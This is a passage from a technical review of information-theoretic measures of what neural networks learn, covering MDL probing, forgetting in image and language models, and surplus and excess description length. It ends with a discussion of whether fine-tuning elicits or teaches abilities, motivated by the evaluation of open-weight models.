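| Model | Earlier training | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 100 examples | Accuracy, 10,000 examples | L_IA (k-nats) |
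|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, distorted CIFAR | 86.6% | 87.9% | 93.3% | 4.05 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 10.0% | 62.5% | 93.1% | 3.07 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 10.0% | 61.7% | 92.9% | 2.64 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 10.0% | 58.9% | 91.8% | 2.44 |
| ResNet-18 | Distorted CIFAR | 70.8% | 71.9% | 84.6% | 1.33 |
| VGG11 | ImageNet | 10.0% | 48.7% | 87.9% | 0.55 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 10.0% | 47.1% | 86.7% | 0 |
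| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 10.0% | 46.6% | 82.6% | −0.49 |

In the original table, L_IA has a superscript 1. This marks a footnote about the unit and does not mean k = 1.

Training on a similar task helped most when examples were scarce. With 100 examples, the ResNet-18 trained on distorted CIFAR was 13 points ahead of the one trained on ImageNet, but with 10,000 it was 7 points behind. L_IA is higher overall for the ImageNet network, and highest for the network trained on both. Some of that network's 4.05 k-nats could be memorised labels, if the distorted images included copies of images in the coding set.

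The networks without distorted CIFAR all start at 10% accuracy because their output layer for the ten classes is new and untrained. Their accuracy without examples therefore doesn't indicate what the other layers contain.

For most of these models, L_IA adds little to an ordinary accuracy test. It ranks seven of the eight networks in the same order as accuracy does, whether with 100 examples or 10,000. It is more useful for the eighth, which was trained only on distorted CIFAR and whose rank depends on the number of examples.

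The language models show the same pattern on MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of sentence pairs. The reference model was the smaller version of BERT. Additional training on SNLI, a similar dataset, gave this model an L_IA of 1.44 k-nats, compared with 0.79 for the larger version of BERT without that training. The smaller model with SNLI training scored higher with 1,000 examples (69.6% to 61.5%), but the larger model scored higher with 50,000 (79.8% to 78.2%).

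The length of the coding set can determine which model ranks higher. XLNet-large had a higher L_IA than RoBERTa-large, 2.30 k-nats to 1.90. It was also almost 8 points more accurate with 1,000 examples, but RoBERTa-large was 1.3 points more accurate with 50,000. Zhang and colleagues used a coding set of 10,000 labels, and a much longer one might have reversed the order.

### Reading labels from a network's activations

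Training during an L_IA measurement can change all of a network's weights, whereas probing leaves them unchanged. Researchers run the network on text, record its activations (the numbers its layers compute), and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict labels from them. High accuracy is meant to show that the activations contain information about the labels, but a large enough probe can learn a lot by itself.

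*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the codelength of the labels instead of the probe's accuracy, computing it block by block from the first 0.1% of the data. If the activations encode the labels clearly, the probe learns from few examples and the code is short.

The method was tested on ELMo, a language model pretrained on 5.5 billion words. In one task, the probe had to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe that memorises these tags can also predict them when the words appear in new sentences, which isn't possible with random labels on photographs.

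| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kbits) | Codelength, random tags (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate there on the random tags, which are fixed for each word, than on the real ones, which can depend on the sentence ("run" can be a noun or a verb). Yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173, or about 0.32 and 0.18 bits per word. A probe can learn a word's random tag only from examples of that word, but it can often predict a real tag from similar words.

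Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Random tags gave higher accuracy in eight of them, but real tags gave a shorter code in all ten. The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 were so close that the random seed changed which layer scored higher, but their codelengths remained clearly different.

In another test, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Judged by accuracy alone, pretraining these layers would seem to have achieved little.

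A short code shows that a probe can learn the labels easily from the activations, but not that the network uses that information in its own predictions.

### Forgetting in image classifiers

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often becomes much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To study it, Zhang and colleagues divided Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, into four tasks of 50 classes each. They trained a ResNet on the tasks in turn, with a separate output layer for each, and then measured its accuracy and L_IA on all four. The reference model was an untrained network.

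They compared plain sequential training with several methods that are meant to reduce forgetting. One of these, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss when the network trains on a new task:

penalty = c · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ* is its value after the earlier tasks, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the predictions on those tasks depend on the weight. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to important weights but lets the others change to fit the new task.

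Another method, incremental moment matching, averages the weights that the network had after each task. The final test was to learn all 200 classes together from 10,000 examples.

| Training | Average accuracy on the four tasks | Total L_IA on the four tasks (k-nats) | Accuracy on the later 200-class task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one task after another | 27.9% | 41.8 | 33.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.5% | 38.6 | 29.7% |
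| Incremental moment matching (one version) | 38.9% | 44.8 | 32.8% |
| All four tasks together | 62.2% | 57.3 | 38.6% |

Plain training gave much lower accuracy on the four tasks than elastic weight consolidation did, but a higher L_IA and better results on the later task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on past tasks is largely irrelevant to future learning, whereas L_IA is related to it. But across all seven sequential methods, accuracy on the four tasks has a correlation of about −0.86 with accuracy on the later task, which suggests that past accuracy is relevant too. The correlation for L_IA is about 0.61. Both figures are uncertain with only seven methods, but methods that protect a network's old answers may make it less able to learn new ones.

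Plain training has the higher total because the total includes the fourth task, which the network had only just learned, so the total does not show which method forgot less. On the fourth task, plain training has an L_IA of 13.9 k-nats and elastic weight consolidation has 8.9. On the first three tasks, plain training retains 28.0 k-nats and elastic weight consolidation retains 29.8. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on four news topics in turn, plain training again had the higher total, but elastic weight consolidation retained more about the first three topics.

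L_IA can remain high when accuracy is zero. In one experiment with elastic weight consolidation, Zhang and colleagues put all classes in a single output layer. Accuracy on the first three tasks was 0.0% because training on later tasks had taught the network to choose only the newest classes. But the network's L_IA on those first three tasks was 28.1 k-nats, compared with 29.8 when each task had its own output layer.

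This can happen if a network still distinguishes 50 classes perfectly but no longer matches its outputs to the right classes. There are 50! ways to match outputs to classes, so specifying the right one takes ln 50!, or about 148 nats. Accuracy could therefore fall to zero while L_IA fell by as little as 0.15 k-nats. A real network would need more information to relearn the matching, but the amount could still be small compared with the roughly 10 k-nats that it retained about each task.

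Zhang and colleagues also retrained only the output layers, which contain less than 2% of the weights. This raised average accuracy after plain training from 27.9% to 56.7%, almost the same as for networks each trained on a single task. They argue that catastrophic forgetting "is not really catastrophic", because plain training keeps over 70% of the information a network gains from learning all the tasks together.

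### Remembering or relearning

The network keeps training during an L_IA measurement, so L_IA counts information that the network can recover with the help of new labels. Without that retraining, the network still gives wrong answers. For example, a self-driving car that needs 1,000 labelled examples to recognise pedestrians again has, for practical purposes, forgotten them.

Using an untrained network as the reference also causes a problem. Training on any set of photographs teaches a network about edges, textures and shapes, which help with other photographs too. A network that had not been trained on the first task would therefore still have a positive L_IA on it after learning the other three.

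*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a network retains from a task after training on later ones. They trained one network on a sequence of 19 small image tasks and others on the same sequence with one task left out. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer on the omitted task. Immediately after learning a task, the full network was 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate on it than the network that skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Almost all of what the full network seemed to have retained from a task was information it could also have learned from the other tasks.

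Hess and colleagues showed that the lost information was useful by saving a copy of the network after every task and combining the activations of all the copies. Not counting gains from the first task, the combined copies improved almost three times as much on an unseen task as the single network did.

L_IA could include the same control if M_r were a network trained on every task except the one being measured. The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. After training on the animals, a network gained 0.54 k-nats from the vehicles if they were new to it, and 0.48 if it had learned them before the animals. If it ended up equally good at the task either way, the earlier training on vehicles still accounted for only 0.06 k-nats, or 11% of 0.54. With the tasks reversed, the gains were 1.45 and 0.80 k-nats, so the earlier training accounted for 45%. The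 0.06 k-nat difference is smaller than the likely error in these measurements, but neither result supports the claim that the network kept most of what was specific to the earlier task.

Some networks forget less than others. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, which retraining the output layer can repair, from deep forgetting, which it cannot. In image classifiers trained from scratch and never shown old examples again, the activations for old classes soon resembled those for classes the network had never learned. Replaying even a small number of old examples prevented most deep forgetting, but repairing the outputs took many more. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, but pretraining had already given them good general features, so this result may partly reflect information that was never specific to the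 old task.

### Forgetting in language models

Invented facts make it easier to tell remembering from relearning, because a model can't learn them from anything else in the training data. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

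To see what was left, they briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for a copy from the end of training. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model must still have contained the facts, though it had mostly lost the ability to retrieve them.

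When a model learns a fact, a sentence stating that fact takes fewer bits to encode. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) looked for surviving facts without any retraining, by measuring how much of this saving remained after the model had learned later facts. About 69% of the saving remained for facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use to answer any test question. The model usually answered with the newest fact instead.

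Two more studies distinguish a quick loss of access to information from a slower loss of the information itself. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on new facts whose answers came from a different list than the answers to some old facts. Recall of these old facts collapsed, partly returned even though the model never saw them again, and then slowly declined. During the collapse, the activations for all these facts shifted together towards the new answers. Subtracting this shared shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

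They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Recall of the old facts partly returned during training when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. In the product case, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret them in their input. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training. A measurement shortly after the new training could therefore show nearly all the information intact, and a much later one could show it eroding, even though the model's outputs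 would look the same both times.

The saving from earlier learning can be modest, however. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, then trained it on other facts, which made it partly forget the first ones. The model relearned them faster than it learned them in matched runs, where it had seen the same names and answers but never learned which belonged together. But relearning took only about 18% fewer updates than learning new facts. The surviving information may look so much smaller in Zhou's experiment because Zhou retaught each fact directly, whereas Zheng and colleagues restored access to many facts by training the model on others.

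Some forgetting is unavoidable when a model has little spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained two small models mainly on English and then on Spanish. During the Spanish training, they penalised the models for changing their predictions on text the models had generated beforehand. The model originally trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and was close to its capacity, so it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was.

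For models in practical use, researchers have mostly measured outputs. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before but not after, and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a model still has but does not show. L_IA could help to separate the two, but a proper control would require pretraining a model without the knowledge in question, which is rarely practical outside experiments with invented facts.

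## Can the generalisable part be read from one training run?

Measuring L_IT takes a lot of compute because it requires two more prequential runs over fresh labels after training. But training already produces a prequential codelength, the sum of the network's losses on examples it had not yet trained on. Prequential regret comes from the same run, but it counts memorised labels as learning. Surplus description length (SDL) and excess description length (EDL) instead start from the codelength and subtract the bits a good predictor would still need to encode labels of the same kind.

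### Rankings that change with dataset size

SDL comes from research on representations, the forms a classifier's inputs can take, such as raw pixels or the activations of a pretrained network. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the ranking of two representations by codelength can reverse between a small dataset and a large one.

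In one of their examples, each input is a string of binary digits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the string has 100 digits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A classifier that receives only the copy needs 0.47 bits for every label, however many labels it has been trained on. A learner that receives the string, and is designed to look for this kind of rule, needs one bit for each label whose input can't be built by combining earlier inputs, and no bits for the others. At most 100 inputs can require a bit, so its code never exceeds 100 bits. The noisy copy gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the string gives the shorter code after that.

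Whitney and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST with three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and the code from an autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses each image to eight numbers and reconstructs the image from them, but the classifier receives only the eight numbers. The table gives their results in nats.

| Representation | Codelength, 60 labels | Codelength, 31,936 labels | Loss after 31,936 labels | SDL, tolerance 0.1 |
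|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 123 | 2,165 | 0.05 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 0.10 | 1,837 |
| Autoencoder | 94 | 4,898 | 0.13 | over 1,705 |

The autoencoder has the shortest code with 60 labels, and the CIFAR-10 network has the shortest with 31,936. By then, raw pixels also give a lower loss than the autoencoder, but their code is still about 100 nats longer because it includes their higher losses on the early labels. In a test of ELMo's layers, the lowest layer gave the shortest code with 461 labels and by far the longest with 474,838.

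### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the quality of the predictor instead of the amount of data. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and adds up the loss above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i labels. Once the loss has fallen to ε, further labels add nothing to SDL, so it does not depend on the size of the dataset. If the data run out first, the sum is a lower bound on SDL. With 60 labels and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, Whitney and colleagues could give only lower bounds for all three MNIST representations.

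A simpler version of their definition subtracts the lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of the labels given the inputs. This version is often unbounded, although they describe it as bounded. When a learner estimates the bias of a coin, its excess loss after i tosses is about 1/(2i) nats, so the sum over n tosses grows without limit, like ½ ln n. Setting the tolerance slightly above the entropy makes the sum finite.

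However, the ranking can depend on the tolerance, as it did on the number of labels. At a tolerance of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network is clearly the best of the three. At 0.7, the autoencoder would be the best, because its loss falls to 0.7 within 60 labels. Its SDL would be about 52 nats, against more than 80 for the CIFAR-10 network. The advantage of SDL is that the researcher has to state the tolerance. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest setting it to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

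SDL also takes many training runs. To estimate L(i) on MNIST, Whitney and colleagues trained a classifier eight times at each of 20 dataset sizes, for a total of 160 runs per representation. This takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large network.

### Three subtractions from one codelength

Donoway and colleagues avoid both the tolerance and the repeated training. They take the losses from a single run and subtract the test loss of the network that the run produced:

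EDL = prequential codelength − n × test loss of the final network

They also restate SDL for a finite dataset of n examples, as the prequential codelength minus n times the lowest expected loss the architecture can achieve. In this form, SDL, EDL and regret all start from the prequential codelength. Suppose 1,000 real labels take 900 bits to encode, the final network has a training loss near zero and a test loss of 0.2 bits, and the lowest achievable expected loss is 0.1 bits.

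| Measure | What it subtracts | Amount subtracted (bits) | Result (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | Codelength of the training labels under the final network | about 0 | about 900 |
| SDL | n × best possible loss | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 800 |
| EDL | n × final test loss | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 | 700 |

EDL is 100 bits lower than SDL because the final network needs 0.1 bits more per label than the best possible one. Apart from sampling error in the test loss, EDL cannot exceed SDL. Regret is 200 bits higher than EDL, and this 200-bit difference is n times the gap between test loss and training loss. If further training memorises more labels without changing the test loss, regret rises and EDL stays the same. The original SDL sum could be larger than 800 bits, because it continues past label 1,000 until the loss falls to the tolerance.

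Yang and colleagues object that EDL depends on a test set and so does not measure a model's complexity from training alone. But EDL needs the test loss to leave out memorised labels. If training makes a single pass over the data, a separate test set is unnecessary because the last losses on the curve already estimate the test loss. EDL is then roughly the area under the curve and above the final loss, and Finzi and colleagues use this area as their quick estimate.

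### Measuring EDL

The procedure needs little beyond an ordinary training log:

1. During the first pass through the data, record the loss on each batch before training on it, and add up these losses over all examples.
2. Continue training for as many passes as are useful. Later passes add nothing to the codelength.
3. Measure the final network's average loss on a test set from the same task.
4. Multiply that loss by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the codelength.

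Later passes still affect EDL through the test loss. Suppose the test loss in the example is 0.35 bits after the first pass, which gives an EDL of 550 bits. If the loss then falls to 0.2, EDL rises to 700 bits, and if the network later overfits and the loss rises to 0.4, EDL drops to 500 bits. To estimate the most that a network can extract from a dataset, Donoway and colleagues recommend stopping before overfitting begins and using the network with the best validation loss.

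Step 4 multiplies any error in the test loss by the number of training labels. If the losses on individual test examples have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the average over 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.016 bits. This becomes 16 bits with 1,000 training labels and 1,600 bits with 100,000, so a larger training set needs a larger test set.

EDL also depends on how fast the network learned. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs of gradient descent on a simple regression problem, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate. If both run until they converge, they reach the same solution, but the slower one has higher losses during the first pass. If their codelengths were 900 and 1,200 bits and both had a test loss of 0.2 bits, their EDLs would be 700 and 1,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence useful because training procedures differ in how efficiently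 they extract information. But if the two final networks are identical, the extra 300 bits cannot be information stored in the slower one. EDL therefore measures how many excess bits a particular procedure takes to reach a network, and a better procedure may take fewer to reach the same one.

### When EDL cannot be negative

If no training step worsens the expected loss, EDL is non-negative on average. To prove this, let L(θ) be the expected loss on a new example for a network with weights θ, and let θ* be the final weights.

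1. When the network encodes label i, its weights θᵢ₋₁ depend only on earlier examples. The label is therefore as new to the network as a test label, and its expected cost is the average of L(θᵢ₋₁).
2. The expected prequential codelength is the sum of these averages over all n labels.
3. The test set is independent of training, so the expected amount subtracted is n times the average of L(θ*).
4. The expected EDL is therefore the sum, over i = 1 to n, of the average of L(θᵢ₋₁) − L(θ*).
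5. If no step raises the expected loss on average, the final network is on average at least as good as every earlier one. No term in the sum is negative, so neither is the total.

The condition is strict. If a network already makes the best possible predictions, any training step that changes them violates the condition, because the expected loss can only rise. The condition must also hold during later passes, when the network sees the same examples again and may begin to memorise them. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that large learning rates, overtraining and memorising can all violate it. However, a much weaker condition is enough for the conclusion. By step 4, the expected EDL is non-negative whenever the final network's expected loss is no higher than the average during the first pass.

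### The generalisation bound

Dividing step 4 by n gives a result that Donoway and colleagues call a "generalization bound":

initial loss − final loss = (initial loss − average loss in the first pass) + EDL / n

All the losses here are expected losses on new examples. The equation follows from the definition of EDL and holds for any training procedure, because the average loss is subtracted once and added once inside EDL, so it cancels.

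Suppose the 1,000 labels in the example come from ten classes and the network starts by guessing. Its loss then starts at 3.32 bits, averages 0.9 during the first pass and ends at 0.2. The total drop is 3.12 bits, of which 2.42 come from the first term and 0.70 from EDL per example. The drop is more than four times EDL per example, although Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound on the improvement in expected loss. If no step worsens the expected loss, the first term cannot be negative, so EDL per example is a lower bound on the total drop.

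Most generalisation bounds use the training data to limit how badly a network can do on new examples. This identity cannot do that, because computing EDL already requires the loss on new examples.

### EDL and SDL on large datasets

Donoway and colleagues also state that EDL converges to SDL as the dataset grows. Their proof shows that the difference per example goes to zero if the network approaches the best possible loss. This is a weak result because SDL per example also goes to zero.

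The SDL and EDL totals can remain far apart. Suppose that training makes one pass over n examples and that the excess loss after i examples is 1/√i bits. SDL is then about 2√n bits. The final network's excess loss is 1/√n bits per example, so EDL subtracts another n × 1/√n = √n bits, which leaves about √n. With 10,000 examples, SDL is about 200 bits and EDL is about 100. With a million, they are about 2,000 and 1,000.

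More generally, if the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/i^a, with a between 0 and 1, the ratio of EDL to SDL approaches a. The two agree closely only if the excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/i. On tasks with slow, steady improvement, EDL may therefore be a small fraction of SDL at any dataset size.

### Rules that apply to rare inputs

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified learners to show what affects EDL. In one of them, the inputs fall into separate sub-populations, each with its own rule. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of all inputs lowers the expected test loss by πΔ bits. For example, a rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of inputs lowers the test loss by only 0.02 bits.

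They conclude that a sub-population's contribution to EDL is also proportional to its share. This would be true if the average excess loss during training were the same for every sub-population, but it is usually higher on rare ones because the learner has seen fewer examples of them. Suppose one rule applies to half of all inputs and another to 1%, each lowers the loss by 2 bits on the inputs it applies to, and the network learns each after ten such inputs. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the network uses 2 extra bits on each of the ten examples before it learns a rule, so each rule adds 20 bits to EDL. However, the common rule lowers the average test loss by 1 bit and the rare one by 0.02 bits. Once the network has learned a rule, the rule's contribution to EDL depends on how hard it was to learn, not on how often it applies.

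The training and test sets must also come from the same mixture of inputs. Suppose all 1,000 training examples come from the rare 1%, and after 10 of them the network learns the rule, which lowers its loss on such inputs from 3 bits to 1. The prequential codelength is 10 × 3 + 990 × 1 = 1,020 bits. On a test set from the full mixture, the other inputs still take 3 bits each, so the average loss is 2.98 bits. EDL is then 1,020 − 1,000 × 2.98 = −1,960 bits, even though training slightly improved the network.

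### Tasks with many concepts

Another simplified learner has to master K equally common concepts. It needs Δ additional bits for an example of any concept it has not met, and none after meeting the concept once. After n examples it has met about K(1 − e^(−n/K)) concepts, each of which added Δ bits to the codelength. A test example belongs to a concept it has not met with probability e^(−n/K). EDL is therefore

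EDL = KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)) − nΔe^(−n/K)

The table works this out for 100 concepts at 3 bits each.

| Training examples | Concepts met | Additional bits in the codelength | Additional bits for n new examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 63 | 190 | 110 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 179 | 83 | 250 | 90 | 160 | 0.90 |
| 460 | 99 | 297 | 14 | 283 | 0.62 |
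| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 0.1 | 300 | 0.30 |

The first ten examples add almost nothing to EDL, even though the network memorises all of them, because few test examples belong to the concepts covered so far. EDL per example then rises, peaks and falls as new examples repeat earlier concepts.

Donoway and colleagues' main text places the accelerating phase near K ln K examples, or about 460 here, when the learner has seen almost every concept. The formula places it earlier, with total EDL growing fastest at n = K and EDL per example peaking at n = 1.79K, when the learner has seen only 83% of the concepts. Their appendix also gives the 1.79K figure.

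### Learning the answer format

A network may also have to learn how to phrase an answer, such as "The answer is 12" instead of "12". Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format can hide how the network learns the task itself. Suppose the format initially adds 2 bits to the loss and the task adds 3 bits. The format's contribution falls steadily to zero over ten examples, while the task's contribution takes 1,000 examples to do so.

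At ten examples, EDL per example is about 1 bit, almost all of it from the format. It falls to about 0.25 bits at 80 examples, because the network has finished learning the format and has barely started learning the task. It then rises to 1.5 bits at 1,000 examples and declines from there. Someone who stopped at 80 examples could wrongly conclude that the network had little left to learn.

The format accounts for only 10 of the 1,510 bits, so it mainly distorts measurements on small datasets. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the losses on the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

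### Random labels and overconfidence

EDL is meant to be zero when the labels are random. With ten classes, encoding each label takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, if the network gives every class equal probability. If its test loss stays at 2.3 nats, EDL for n labels is 2.3n − 2.3n = 0. Donoway and colleagues argue that memorising does not change this result, because it does not help predict new labels.

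But memorising can make predictions on new labels much worse. Suppose that a network has memorised 1,000 random labels and now gives 99% to one class for each new photograph, with the remaining 1% divided among the other nine. It is right a tenth of the time, as often as guessing, but its test loss is

−0.1 × ln 0.99 − 0.9 × ln(0.01/9) ≈ 6.1 nats

If the network became overconfident only after the first pass, the prequential codelength is still about 2,300 nats, so EDL is about 2,300 − 6,100 = −3,800 nats. If it was overconfident from early in the first pass, the codelength is also too high, and the two errors largely cancel.

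The proof for random labels relies on the earlier result that EDL is non-negative on average to rule out negative values. That result requires that no step worsen the expected loss, but the expected loss does get worse when a network becomes overconfident about random labels.

EDL on random labels can also be positive. A pretrained network that starts out confident in the true labels will have high losses until it learns to spread its probability evenly. What it learns is generalisable information, since it also lowers the loss on new random labels. A small positive EDL therefore does not prove that a pattern connects inputs to labels.

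Overconfidence also affects EDL on real labels. A ten-class network that is right 85% of the time and always gives 99.9% to its chosen class has a test loss of 1.97 bits. If its 1,000 training labels took 900 bits to encode, its EDL is about −1,070 bits, even though it has learned the task. L_IT is less affected because the network continues to train during the coding run and can correct its confidence after a few labels. EDL subtracts the final network's test loss n times, with no further training to correct the overconfidence. Early stopping reduces the problem, and adjusting the network's confidence on held-out labels before measuring the test loss would too.

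### How many bits one label can carry

Donoway and colleagues argue that a single label can provide many bits of information about which rule governs a task, even if the label has only two possible values. They imagine a learner that considers m equally likely rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero.

Their formal statement excludes the case the argument is about, because it assumes that exactly one rule predicts the label seen and that the same number of rules predicts each possible label. Each label then has exactly one rule, so there must be as many labels as rules. With two labels, there can be only two rules, and the learner gains one bit.

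Dropping the second assumption gives a case that works. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and the label is yes or no. For a certain input, one rule predicts yes and the other 1,023 predict no. If the label is yes, encoding it takes 10 bits, because the learner had given it a probability of 1/1,024. Seeing that label also removes all 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. The learner then predicts perfectly, so EDL is 10 bits too. This contradicts another part of the formal statement, that one example can never add more to EDL than the logarithm of the number of labels, which is 1 bit here.

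A binary label can therefore carry many bits, but only when it is unexpected. In this example, the answer is no 1,023 times out of 1,024, and each no carries only about 0.0014 bits, which brings the average down to about 0.011 bits. The average is highest, at exactly one bit, for an input on which half the rules answer yes and half answer no. The mutual information between a label and the rule is also an average, and it never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it can be as large as log₂ m when the label's entropy is small.

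*When Thoughts Become Memory* reports a large individual saving in codelength. A network had to predict whether points in space lay inside an object. Removing the 300 input points that showed a particular feature lowered the average probability it gave to the correct answer at that feature from 0.98 to 0.0014, and raised the codelength by 17.66 bits per point.

The limit of one bit on average assumes that the learner's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. If a network gives yes a probability of 1/1,024 and the answer is always yes, every label takes 10 bits until the network adjusts. *When Thoughts Become Memory* calls this correction of mistaken expectations "prior repair" and separates it from information about the particular answer.

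In another sense, one answer can settle more bits than it conveys. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) describes a learner who faces two yes-or-no questions and already knows that their answers differ. Hearing one answer conveys one bit but settles both questions, each of which had one bit of uncertainty. With 1,000 questions and only two possible rules, which disagree on every question, one answer would settle 1,000 bits, counting each question's uncertainty separately.

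Prequential coding counts the uncertainty shared by the 1,000 labels only once. A learner that doesn't know the rule would discover it from the first label and predict the rest perfectly, so knowing the rule in advance saves just one bit. A small amount of information measured this way can still produce a large improvement in accuracy. According to *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to language models, when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to bring out much of its best performance.

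## Does fine-tuning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

A language model can fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because it has the ability but does not show it. Both kinds of model can get the same score, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can raise both scores by the same amount. Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to help tell the two cases apart. They call it elicitation when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching when the model has to learn the ability from the new examples.

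The difference matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune. Releasing weights is irreversible, as Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out, so developers need to know beforehand what others could make the model do. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

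In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" capability level for biological risk. This kind of test measures how capable fine-tuning can make a model, but not how much new information the model needs to get there. That amount matters because someone with few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability.

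### Two patterns in EDL

*Bits That Count* measured EDL in several model families on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues preview a companion paper that appears to be the same study. They list its models as Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. They report that as the dataset grows, EDL per label token falls steadily when fine-tuning brings out an existing ability, but rises at first when it teaches a new one.

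EDL per example equals the average loss during the first pass minus the final test loss. If the ability is latent, a few examples bring the test loss close to its minimum. Later examples add little to the codelength, so EDL per example falls. If the model has to learn many separate things, the first few examples barely lower the test loss, so EDL per example rises before it falls, as it did for the learner with 100 equally common concepts.

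The table compares that learner with an imaginary model that has already learned all 100 concepts and needs only one example to start using them. Both start with a loss of 3 bits per label and end near zero.

| Training examples | EDL per example, no concepts known (bits) | EDL per example, all concepts known (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 180 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
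| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

After 1,000 examples, the first model has absorbed 300 bits and the second only 3, although both have improved equally. *Bits That Count* likewise finds that, for comparable performance, eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one.

However, a falling curve shows only that the model learned most of what it needed from fewer examples than the smallest dataset contained. Learning a new but very simple rule could produce the same curve. Interpreting the total also requires the scores, because EDL is close to zero both for a model that learned nothing and for one that already did the task perfectly.

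### What a single example can unlock

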